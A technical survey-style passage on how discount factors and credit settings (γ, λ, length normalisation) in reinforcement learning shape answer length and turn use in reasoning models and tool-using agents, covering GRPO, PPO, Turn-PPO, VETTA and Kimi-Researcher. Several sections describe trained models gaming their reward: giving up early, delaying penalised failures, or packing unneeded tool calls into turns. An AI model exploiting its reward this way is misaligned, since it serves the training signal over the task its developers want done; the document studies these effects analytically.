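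The agent received a reward only at the end of each episode, after returning or missing a single ball, so taking more steps didn't add reward. Changing the step length could still have changed how heavily the agent discounted that reward. But the ball's flight largely determines when an episode ends, so the change in discounting would have affected most outcomes about equally. Longer steps should have made learning easier in one respect, since the agent had fewer decisions to assign credit to.

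Richter and colleagues compared five controllers. The best one let the agent choose a position and a velocity for each joint, and the software ensured that the joint could reach both in time. It largely kept its performance at the slower rate, while the other four lost more. Three of those let the agent choose only a position, a velocity or an acceleration, and the fourth let it choose targets that the joint couldn't reach.

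Richter and colleagues attribute the difference to how much control each action gives the agent over the next stretch of movement. Slower reactions alone can't explain it, because all five controllers had to wait 128 milliseconds before they could change course. An Atari agent that repeats a button press, or a TARC robot that holds one command, has less control over the next stretch than an agent that can shape a whole movement, so its performance is likely to drop more when decisions become less frequent.

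## Reasoning models discounted for each token

If training discounts a language model's reward once per token, the value of an answer depends on how many tokens it takes. This matters most for reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens of working before they give a final answer. Unlike a robot that holds an action too long, a language model doesn't miss anything between actions, because nothing happens between one token and the next.

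### An answer as a series of decisions

Each token is one step. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is that text with the token added. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that all the randomness comes from the model's choices, since adding a given token to a given text always has the same result.

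The episode ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. In mathematics training, a program then checks the final answer and typically gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Earlier tokens earn nothing. For an answer of T tokens with a final reward R, the return at the start is

γ^(T−1) · R

With γ = 1, the return is R however long the answer is, so the expected return equals the model's chance of answering correctly. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1, and that researchers rarely try other values. The return stays finite without a discount because every answer ends. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), an analysis of training algorithms, also treats writing an answer as an undiscounted task.

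### A price on length

If γ is below 1, a long correct answer earns less than a short correct one. The table shows how much of the reward is left after discounting. It uses γ^T because the exact exponent differs from T by only 1, which hardly matters for long answers.

| Discount per token | Horizon | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 tokens | 13% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
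| 0.999 | 1,000 tokens | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 tokens | 98% | 90% | 61% |

Each additional token takes away a fraction 1 − γ of what is left. At γ = 0.9999, another 1,000 tokens of reasoning are worth writing only if they multiply the chance of a right answer by more than 1.105, for example by raising it from 80% to above 88.4%. (*ProCredit* (2026) calls the same effect a "length tax" in agents with one discount per turn.)

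*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a discount as equivalent to a small penalty per token. The two are close when the model usually succeeds, but the penalty also applies to wrong answers, whereas a discount leaves their reward at zero.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem, for a reward of 1, if it writes 4,000 tokens. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, trying loses 0.4 and earns 0.1 on average, so the model should give up at once. With a discount of 0.9999 per token instead, trying is worth 0.1 × 0.67 = 0.067, which is still better than giving up. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a penalty per token can teach a model to end its answer early instead of solving the problem. The robot that preferred to fall had the same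 incentive to end early.

### Accuracy first, then brevity

A discount can still favour a quick guess over a slow, reliable answer. Ayoub and colleagues illustrate this with three policies for a very short task. The numbers here are one way to fill in their formulas:

- The direct policy always succeeds. It takes 3 steps 80% of the time and 4 steps otherwise, an average of 3.2.
- The rambling policy also always succeeds, but it takes 3 steps only 40% of the time, for an average of 3.6.
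- The hasty policy always takes 2 steps and succeeds 80% of the time.

The direct policy is worth 0.8γ² + 0.2γ³, the rambling one 0.4γ² + 0.6γ³, and the hasty one 0.8γ.

| Discount per step | Direct | Rambling | Hasty | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | direct and rambling tie |
| 0.95 | 0.893 | 0.875 | 0.76 | direct |
| 0.8 | 0.614 | 0.563 | 0.64 | hasty |

Without a discount, the direct and rambling policies score equally. A mild discount favours the direct policy because it is shorter. Below γ ≈ 0.83, saving about one step outweighs a 20% risk of failure, so the hasty policy scores highest.

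The general result works the same way. Let p be a policy's chance of success, L the average length of its successful answers, and ε = 1 − γ. A right answer of T tokens earns (1 − ε)^(T−1), which is about 1 − ε(T − 1) when ε is small. Averaging over all answers gives

expected return ≈ p · [1 − ε(L − 1)]

with an error of at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)ε², where H is the length limit. As ε shrinks, the length term shrinks with it but p doesn't. Any difference in accuracy eventually outweighs any difference in length, and length decides only between equally accurate policies.

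A policy is Blackwell optimal if it remains optimal for every discount from some value below 1 up to 1. The mathematician David Blackwell introduced the idea in 1962. Ayoub and colleagues prove that every such policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful answers on average. If there are finitely many policies to choose from, there is always a discount below 1 beyond which their ranking stays fixed all the way to 1, because the difference between two policies' returns is a polynomial in γ and can change sign only a limited number of times. Training uses policies that pick tokens at random, and there are infinitely many of these, so the finite result applies to the versions that always pick the most likely token.

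How close γ must be to 1 depends on the choices available. Suppose a model can answer 90% of questions correctly in 1,000 tokens each or 91% in 2,000. The longer method is better only if 0.91γ^1000 > 0.90, or γ > 0.999989. Even a discount of 0.9999 favors the shorter method, valuing it at 0.814 and the longer one at 0.745. Ayoub and colleagues derive a general formula for a safe discount, but it depends on the number of possible states, which for a language model is the number of possible texts. They choose γ by trial instead.

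They also conclude that accuracy and length don't trade off until γ falls below the threshold. This is correct, but it doesn't guarantee short answers. If the most accurate policy needs long answers, they stay long when γ is above the threshold.

### Shorter answers with the same accuracy

To test the idea, Ayoub and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. Their reward was

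γ^K · (reward for a right answer) + (reward for correct formatting)

where K counts only the tokens in the reasoning. The model marked its reasoning and its final answer with tags, and the formatting reward for doing this had no discount. They also penalised the model for moving too far from a recent copy of itself, since a sudden push for brevity can make a model stop early and forget how to reason. Shorter answers give the algorithm less text to learn from, so where necessary they sampled more answers in the discounted runs.

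| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.00% | 61.00% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |

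GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and the other tests use competition mathematics. The GSM8K and MATH results are averages over three training runs, each evaluated ten times, and accuracy barely changed in any of them. The ten-point gain on AMC 2023 is less reliable because that test has only 40 questions, so ten points is a difference of four questions.

For each model in the table, they reported the discount that gave the shortest answers among those that matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training. The table therefore shows that a harmless discount existed for each of these models, but finding it requires a search. In a separate series of runs with Qwen3 1.7B, lowering γ kept making answers shorter and could eventually reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts.

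Discounting the entire response, including the final answer, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out the tags that the checking program needed, or dropped zeros from the end of a long number. Neither mistake improves the objective, because at γ = 0.999 leaving out three tokens raises the reward by about 0.3%, while a wrong number loses all of it. The more likely cause is imperfect learning, with a general push towards fewer tokens also suppressing tokens that the answer needed.

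### Giving up on ideas too quickly

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) got much worse results with a discount in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They used PPO to train a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already learned to write long reasoning from another model's examples. A right answer earned between 1 and 2 points, with shorter ones earning more, and each token in a repeated passage incurred a separate penalty of 0.05. They gave the two rewards different discounts. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the discount on the repetition penalty was 0.99.

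| Discount on the correctness reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

With a discount of 0.99, the model did worse on all four tests than before the training. It also used the word "alternatively" more often, which Yeo and colleagues counted as a sign of switching to a new approach. In one extract, it brings up solving an equation, writes that this seems complicated and starts looking for a better way. The researchers suggest that the reward reached only the tokens shortly before the right answer, so the model undervalued the earlier steps.

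The numbers support this explanation. These models could write more than 14,000 tokens, and with a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a useful idea 1,000 tokens before the answer gets only 0.004% of the reward.

Ayoub and colleagues also spread the credit differently. Their discount depends on the total length of the reasoning, and every token in an answer gets the same credit. Yeo and colleagues discounted the reward backwards from the end, as PPO usually does. For a right answer of 2,000 tokens with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.999, the credit is:

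| Position in the answer | Discount on the whole answer | Discount back from the end |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Halfway | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 100 tokens before the end | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| Last token | 0.14 | 1 |

Both methods give the answer the same return at the first token. To improve that return exactly, an algorithm would multiply the credit for token t by another γ^t, which makes the credit equal for every token. PPO normally omits this factor, so the early tokens, where a model chooses its approach, have much less influence on learning than the last few. The two papers also used different algorithms, models and answer lengths, so their results neither contradict each other nor isolate the effect of this difference in credit.

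Yeo and colleagues' reward also penalized wrong answers, and answers that ran past the length limit, by up to 10 points. Discounting discourages long answers only when the final reward is positive. When the final reward is negative, discounting makes a later penalty smaller, which gives the model a reason to delay it.

Lowering the repetition penalty's discount factor from 1 to 0.999, while keeping γ = 1 for the correctness reward, raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.7% to 58.0% but slightly reduced it on AIME 2024. The penalty is applied at the repeated tokens, so a short horizon helps the algorithm identify them as the cause.

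### Changes in length without a discount

Answers can get longer or shorter during training even when γ = 1. Fatemi and colleagues attribute part of this to λ, a setting in PPO that controls how far credit travels back through an answer. (It is also the second decay parameter that Farrahi and Mahmood converted in their robot experiments.)

PPO trains a network to estimate the value function V. With γ = 1, each token produces a surprise,

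δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

which is the reward for the token plus the change in the estimate. The token's advantage is then a fading sum of this surprise and all later ones:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 1, the final reward reaches every token at full strength. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, a token 100 places before the end gets only 0.6% of the final surprise. Lowering λ weakens the signal with distance, as discounting does, but it changes only how the algorithm learns. The objective stays the same because λ, unlike γ, isn't part of the return. If V were exact, the advantages would be correct on average for any λ.

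Fatemi and colleagues' main theorem concerns PPO's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Let R be the surprise at the last token, which they assume is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. Adding up the advantages of all T tokens counts R once for the last token, λ times for the one before, and so on. The total is about R/(1 − λ), or 20R at λ = 0.95. PPO programs usually divide by T, and the loss is the negative of the result:

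loss ≈ −R / [T(1 − λ)]

For a right answer with R = 1, the loss is −0.02 at 1,000 tokens and −0.01 at 2,000, so the shorter answer has the lower loss. For a wrong answer with R = −0.5, the loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.005 at 2,000, so the longer answer has the lower loss. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO shortens right answers and lengthens wrong ones.

The formula leaves out the surprises before the last token. If each is no larger than ε, they can change the result by up to ε/(1 − λ), which is as large as the main term when ε reaches R/T. For a right answer of 1,000 tokens, V only has to change by 0.001 per token to reach that size. But most of these changes have nearly the same weight, so they largely add up to the difference between the last estimate and the first. The total is about (r − V(s₀))/(1 − λ), where r is the final reward and V(s₀) is the estimate at the start.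 Dividing this total by T still gives a smaller result for longer answers.

With λ = 1, the total is RT, so dividing by T leaves R, whatever the answer's length. Fatemi and colleagues advise against this setting because errors in V can add up over the whole answer and make training slow or unstable. But Yeo and colleagues used λ = 1 for most of their experiments and found it effective.

Fatemi and colleagues observed the lengthening when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every answer earned −0.5, and the answers grew longer as the loss fell. They then trained reasoning models on eight problems that the models could sometimes solve, without explicitly rewarding brevity.

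| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 92.9% | 90.3% | 3,718 | 2,041 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 51.7% | 10,510 | 6,632 |

Answers became much shorter, and accuracy in mathematics fell by about two to three points. On a set of science and engineering questions, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 40.6% to 53.1%. λ may not explain all of the shortening, because the objective also favored brevity in another way: an answer that reached the length limit before giving a boxed result earned −1. Yeo and colleagues saw a similar pressure when their models' answers grew to fill the available space.

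Fatemi and colleagues prefer to adjust λ rather than lower γ. A discount below 1 makes V change at every token, even when the model has made no progress, and it can hide the value of an answer that needs more reasoning than the horizon covers.

*Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (Chawla, Salvi and Baidya, 2026) also discounts the model's learning updates instead of the reward. The method gives a token's update less weight if the model was uncertain about the tokens leading up to it, and the selective version does this only in answers that scored below their group's average. A 3-billion-parameter model finished at 84.6% on GSM8K with or without the selective version. A smaller model finished at 68.6% with it and 66.0% without it, but the margin of error was about four points.

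### The dispute over GRPO

GRPO has no V and no λ. It subtracts the group's average reward from an answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and gives every token in the answer the resulting advantage. It then divides each answer's contribution by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by length biases learning. For the same advantage, each token in a 2,000-token answer gets half as strong an update as each token in a 1,000-token answer. The algorithm therefore reinforces short right answers more than long ones, and discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

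Reasoning models often write more as training continues, which many researchers took as a sign of deeper thinking. Liu and colleagues suggest that the division by length may be partly responsible. They removed it, along with the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers then stopped growing steadily longer, and reasoning performance did not decline. They also found that several popular PPO implementations had divided by length before GRPO existed.

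Fatemi and colleagues agree that GRPO lengthens wrong answers and shortens right ones, but they reject Liu and colleagues' explanation. They point out that a longer answer has more terms to add up as well as a larger number to divide by, so the average doesn't simply shrink. This is true of the loss, since the average of T equal advantages is the same for any T. But Liu and colleagues' argument is about the updates, and dividing by T weakens the update from each token. Fatemi and colleagues' own theorem about short and long right answers is also about updates, and it contains the ratio of the two lengths because of the same division.

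The size of the loss does not reliably indicate which answer lengths an algorithm favours. The table shows the total advantage of an answer and omits the smaller surprises.

| | Divided by length | Not divided |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.95 | 20R/T | 20R |
| λ = 1 | R | RT |

With λ = 1 and no division by T, a long right answer has a lower loss than a short one. On average, these updates improve accuracy without making answers longer or shorter, although by the reasoning in the PPO theorem, training should favour long right answers. The table also shows that the theorem's dependence on length comes from the division by T. A smaller λ moves credit towards the end of the answer, but without the division the total would be about 20R for answers of any length.

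Fatemi and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on the division. When a wrong answer ends at some point, GRPO makes the end token less likely there, which should make answers longer. But when a wrong answer continues past that point, GRPO also makes continuing less likely. The net effect depends on how many answers end there, how many continue, and how well each group scores.

Removing the length bias doesn't necessarily change conclusions about accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only right answers with training on only wrong ones, and the performance trends stayed the same with Liu and colleagues' correction.

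If all answers in a group are wrong, they all have an advantage of zero, and GRPO learns only from the penalty for moving away from the original model. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on four olympiad problems it couldn't solve, and its answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because this penalty is smaller for short answers. Under PPO, constant failure had made answers longer. In both experiments every answer earned the same reward, so the reward for correctness didn't favor either length.

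GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes the effect of a discount. Suppose a group contains two right answers, of 200 and 300 tokens. At γ = 0.9999, their rewards are about 0.980 and 0.970, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1 and −1. At γ = 0.99999, the rewards differ by only 0.001, but the advantages are still about 1 and −1. So when all answers in a group are right, moving γ closer to 1 hardly weakens the incentive for brevity, even though length then matters much less in the objective.

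### The same text in more tokens

Models use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. At γ = 0.9999, a right answer of 1,000 tokens keeps 90% of its reward. If another tokeniser splits the same text into 1,300 tokens, the answer keeps 88%. These figures follow from the formula for the return, so changing the tokeniser can change which answer a model should give.

Suppose a model can answer briefly and be right 77% of the time, or write three times as much and be right 95% of the time.

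| Tokeniser | Brief answer | Value | Long answer | Value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tokens | 1,000 tokens | 0.697 | 3,000 tokens | 0.704 | long |
| More tokens | 1,300 tokens | 0.676 | 3,900 tokens | 0.643 | brief |

The conversion rule for time steps also works for tokens. If every text takes 1.3 times as many tokens with a new tokeniser, the new discount should be 0.9999^(1/1.3) ≈ 0.999923. But tokenisers don't differ by the same factor on every text. One might need 10% more tokens than another for English prose and 60% more for computer code, in which case no single discount would preserve all the original choices. Even with one tokeniser, a model that can reason equally well in two languages should use the language that takes fewer tokens.

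Whether this is a mistake depends on what the discount represents. If it represents the computation used, tokens may be the right unit, because the model runs once for each one. The text that takes 1,300 tokens requires more computation, so the discount needs no conversion. If it represents a reader's time, a discount per word would be more suitable.

With γ = 1, the reward for a right answer doesn't depend on the tokeniser, but the effects of other settings do. At λ = 0.95, credit reaches back about 20 tokens, which cover less text if the tokens are shorter. Shorter tokens also leave room for less reasoning within a length limit. Yeo and colleagues' repetition penalty is a rate reward, applied to every repeated token, so a repeated paragraph would lose 1.3 times as many points if it were split into 1.3 times as many tokens.

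## Language-model agents scored by token or by turn

A language-model agent that uses tools works in turns. In each turn, it writes a response, usually some reasoning and a tool call such as a web search, and then reads the result. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the agent might have to find a large camouflage hoodie for under $60. It searches, opens a product page, chooses the size and colour, and buys the hoodie. This takes perhaps ten turns but can take thousands of tokens, and a designer can count either a turn or a token as a step.

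### One conversation, two decision problems

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines the decision problem at both the token level and the turn level. At the token level, each action is one token, as it is for reasoning models, except that a whole page of search results may arrive at the end of a response. At the turn level, each action is a complete response and the state is the conversation up to the latest result, so anything unpredictable in the environment happens between actions.

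The same model acts in both the token-level and turn-level problems, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the two problems also have the same return if γ = 1 and the rewards and stopping rules match. In that case the choice between them affects only learning, but if γ is below 1 it also affects the objective.

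A discount of 0.95 per turn is ordinary. It gives a horizon of 20 turns, and a success ten turns away keeps 60% of its value. If the same discount is applied per token, a reward 100 tokens away keeps only 0.6% of its value, and a single response may be longer than that. Li and colleagues report that the discount γ and λ (the setting that controls how far credit travels back) must both stay at 1 in the token-level version, because even a tiny reduction keeps the final reward from reaching the early tokens and makes training diverge.

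If every turn had 500 tokens, a discount of 0.95 per turn would equal 0.95^(1/500) ≈ 0.9999 per token. But turns vary in length, so no single conversion works for all of them. If two plans are equally likely to succeed and earn the same reward at the end, discounting by turn favors a plan with a few long turns over one with many short turns, even if it uses more tokens in total.

| Plan | Turns | Tokens written | Value at 0.95 per turn | Value at 0.9999 per token |
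|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long turns | 10 | 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Short turns | 20 | 6,000 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

The agent should choose long turns under one discount and short turns under the other.

A designer can also treat the whole conversation as a single action, as many projects do when they apply GRPO to agents. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) point out that this fixes γ at 1 and removes the incentive to finish quickly, so designers adjust the maximum number of turns instead. To test a per-turn discount, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to guess a number from 1 to 50, giving it "higher" or "lower" as feedback after each guess. Lower values of γ led to fewer turns, and the agents approached the efficiency of binary search, which halves the remaining range each time. In Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a smaller version of the game with γ = 0.9 took around three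 turns throughout training, because the model could already do binary search.

### Kimi-Researcher's discount on correct answers

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes an agent that answers difficult questions using a search tool, a text browser and a coding tool. The company trained it mainly with REINFORCE and based the reward on the final outcome. If the agent answers correctly after T steps, step i receives

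r · γ^(T−i)

where r is the outcome reward and γ is between 0 and 1. A step here is one round of reasoning and acting, so it corresponds to a turn. Since r arrives at the end, this is exactly the discounted return from step i onwards. The table shows the credit for two correct answers with r = 1 and, for illustration, γ = 0.95.

| Step | Correct after 10 steps | Correct after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
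| 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 20 | – | 1 |

The last step gets full credit in both cases, but the first step gets much more credit in the shorter case than in the longer one. Training therefore favours opening moves that lead to a correct answer sooner. Moonshot AI gives the same reason for using the discount.

The discount applies only to correct trajectories. As with reasoning models, discounting a negative reward would penalize a late failure less than an early one, so an agent that expected to fail would gain by continuing to search. Discounting wrong answers would make no difference if they all earned zero, but this system does seem to use negative rewards. An unsigned page on Kimi's website describes penalties for invalid tool calls and for exceeding the limits on context or iterations.

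As with tokens, discounting the reward for correct answers is safer than charging a fixed penalty for every step, which could make it best to give up immediately on hard questions. But the agent may still stop checking too early. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, five more steps are worth taking only if they multiply the chance of a correct answer by at least 1.29.

Kimi-Researcher's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, and Moonshot AI attributes almost all of this gain to reinforcement learning. The agent took an average of 23 steps per task. The company doesn't give the value of γ or compare training with and without the discount, so these results don't show how much the discount contributed. The agent also learned to discard documents it no longer needed, which let it run for 30% more iterations and perform better because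 it could gather more information.

### Credit for turns and for tokens

Turn-PPO, VETTA and Multiscale Policy Optimization all use a network that estimates values, and all assign credit by turn. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, and Ren and colleagues also divide it among the tokens in each response. Their main settings are:

| Method | Discount, γ | Fading of credit, λ |
|---|---|---|
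| Turn-PPO | 0.99 per turn | 0.9 per turn |
| VETTA | 0.95 per turn and 1 per token | 0.95 per turn and 1 per token |
| Multiscale Policy Optimization | 1 | 0.80 per turn and 0.95 per token |

Of these settings, only the discount is part of the objective.

Turn-PPO makes one value estimate per turn and gives every token in that turn's response the same advantage. It also applies PPO's limit on policy changes to the whole response. Li and colleagues tested it on WebShop and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, Turn-PPO earned an average reward of 3.74 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 2.90 for token-level PPO. In WebShop, the two methods differed by only 0.01 to 0.03. Training with GRPO collapsed in three of the five combinations of model and task.

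The change of objective can't explain much of this in WebShop, because the agent had at most ten actions and, with γ = 0.99, a success on the tenth turn still keeps 91% of its value. Fading credit by turn, making fewer value estimates and limiting changes to whole responses could all have helped, but the main comparison changed them together.

VETTA estimates one value for the turn and another for each token. The credit for a token is

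turn advantage + α × (token advantage − average token advantage in the response)

where α sets the strength of the token-level adjustment. In one successful household task, the agent had to look at a book under a lamp. The response that switched on the lamp had a turn advantage of 1.875, and the word "desklamp" received another 0.421, for a total of 2.296.

Subtracting the average matters because the two advantages measure different objectives. With γ = 1 per token, success after 10 turns is worth as much as success after 20, but with γ = 0.95 per turn, the earlier success is worth more. After the subtraction, the turn advantage alone sets the average credit for a response, so the preference for fewer turns remains. Chen and colleagues note that adjustments that sum to zero can still change the model, since each token affects it differently. VETTA therefore may not maximise either return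 exactly.

The next table shows success rates (%) on Sokoban and on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. The sparse version of Sokoban has a reward for finishing and a small penalty for invalid actions. The dense version adds rewards for moving the box onto the target and a penalty for each step.

| Method | Sokoban, sparse | Sokoban, dense | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
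| Token-level PPO | 35.4 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
| Turn-PPO | 78.1 | 78.7 | 50.7 |
| VETTA | 84.9 | 80.7 | 52.2 |

Turn-PPO already achieved most of the gain over token-level PPO. VETTA's lead over Turn-PPO was also small in ALFWorld, the household simulator, where it succeeded in 95.5% of tasks, compared with 94.3% for Turn-PPO.

Chen and colleagues also changed only the credit the policy received, using WebShop and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Success was 67.4% with token credit, 59.8% with turn credit, 55.0% with a plain sum and 72.8% after subtracting the average. These results support subtracting the average, but they don't isolate the effect of token versus turn credit, because the discount also changed from 1 to 0.95 per turn. Each figure comes from one trained model, and the best value of α varied between tasks. Raising α from 1 to 3 increased success from 59.7% to 73.8% in WebShop but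 reduced it from 91.9% to 79.8% in ALFWorld.

Multiscale Policy Optimization keeps γ at 1, so its objective is the same whether the designer counts tokens or turns. It first adds up the surprises within each turn. As with the shaping bonuses, the intermediate values cancel, and the only value terms left are the value at the start of the next turn minus the value at the start of this one. Because λ then applies once per turn, a longer response doesn't weaken the credit passed back to earlier turns. With λ = 0.80, a surprise seven turns later gets 21% of its full weight.

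This suits the agents Ren and colleagues studied, because their estimated values changed mostly between turns. Across 2,048 trajectories averaging eight turns each, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in value within a trajectory. The method then adjusts the credit for individual tokens, using the same subtraction as VETTA. When it updates the policy, it also accounts for how much the probability of the whole response has changed.

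The table shows success rates in per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model. BrowseComp-Plus, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) test search agents.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.3 | 33.9 | 8.5 |
| Token-level PPO | 40.9 | 31.7 | 7.2 |
| Multiscale, turn credit only | 41.8 | 34.2 | 7.9 |
| Multiscale, full method | 48.1 | 39.5 | 9.9 |

The value networks in PPO and the full method both learned to predict the undiscounted final reward, so the gap between the two methods reflects better learning rather than a different objective. The gap also shows that the token-level adjustment contributed more than the move to turns. The full method scored highest on two benchmarks of tool use and automation, but each training setting had only one run, and the scores come from that run's best checkpoint.

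The timing of rewards can also change without changing the objective. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares giving rewards at each turn with giving their properly discounted total at the end. Both methods give every trajectory the same return. In a two-turn search task, the agent answered 50% of questions correctly with rewards at each turn and 33% with the combined total. Learning probably explains much of the difference, but the algorithm also rescaled each turn's reward separately, which can change how much each one counts. With no intermediate rewards, which is a different objective, the agent stopped using the search tool and answered no questions correctly.

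### Packing more into each turn

A per-turn discount gives an agent a reason to do more in each turn. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward keeps 36% of its value after 20 turns and 60% after 10. Finishing a task in 10 turns instead of 20 therefore raises the return by two thirds, even if the agent does the same amount of work.

Some of this packing is useful. An agent that needs two web pages can request both at once instead of waiting for the first. But it can also request pages it may not need, write much longer responses, or put many commands in one program. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second, each tool call takes 2 seconds, and these three plans are equally accurate:

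| Plan | Turns | Calls | Tokens | Time | Value at 0.95 per turn | Value at 0.99 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per turn | 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 80 s | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Two useful calls at once | 10 | 20 | 1,500 | 50 s | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Four calls in a row, half of them useless | 10 | 40 | 3,000 | 140 s | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The per-turn discount gives the last two plans the same value, although one takes almost three times as long and makes twice as many calls. Discounting once per option causes the same problem. The per-second discount gives the two plans different values.

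Packing can also reduce accuracy, because the agent must choose later actions before it sees the results of earlier ones. If a careful 20-turn plan succeeds 90% of the time, a 10-turn plan has a higher return as long as it succeeds more than 54% of the time.

There is no direct evidence that a per-turn discount has made trained agents pack their turns wastefully. The number-guessing game couldn't reveal this, because the agent could make only one guess per turn. Kimi-Researcher explored more than 200 web addresses in an average of 23 steps, or about nine per step, using a search tool that runs queries in parallel. That rate is compatible with packing, but Moonshot AI gives no comparable figure from before training.

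The closest evidence comes from coding agents trained with other incentives. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty that counts tokens, tool calls and turns, and reports that the agent learned to make several calls in parallel under such penalties. This packing may have been efficient, since useless calls were also penalized. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* describes code-search agents trained to make eight calls in parallel and finish in four turns, because each extra turn adds delay. According to ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents*, a summary of this work, calls per turn rose along with the reward during training. These agents learned to pack calls into turns, but their designers wanted them to, and neither example isolates the effect of a discount.

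Training can also make agents take more turns. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that a later coding agent learned to do this on hard problems, and that staff saw it overthink and check its work too often in everyday use.

A direct test would be to train the same agent with discounts of 1 and 0.95 per turn, on tasks that allow several calls at once, and count the turns, calls, tokens and seconds it uses. If the agent took fewer turns with the 0.95 discount but used more calls, tokens and seconds, and was no more accurate, it would be packing unnecessary calls into each turn.

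### Charging for calls, tokens or time

The simplest alternative is a limit on tool calls. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) says that reaching the limit cuts off the agent's work and makes the reward change abruptly, which can destabilise training.

Another method, OTC, bases the reward on both correctness and the number of tool calls. But *Learning When Not to Act* warns that a strong penalty on calls early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools altogether before it has learned when they help.

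Cursor combines several costs. It adds up tokens, tool calls and turns with different weights to get a total effort x, then subtracts a penalty of

[(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

where k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 0.1 and q = 0.5, for example, one more unit of effort adds about 1 to the penalty at the start, 0.71 after 10 units and 0.30 after 100. Extra effort therefore matters most on easy tasks, and the agent can still work for a long time on hard ones. A discount has a similar shape, since at 0.95 per turn the first turn removes 5% of the reward and the twentieth removes 1.9%.

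The weights still determine how much packing is worthwhile. If a turn counts as 1 unit and a call as 0.2, and tokens are ignored, an agent should make up to four unnecessary calls to avoid one more turn. Cursor also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division would greatly magnify small differences in effort when every attempt is equally correct.

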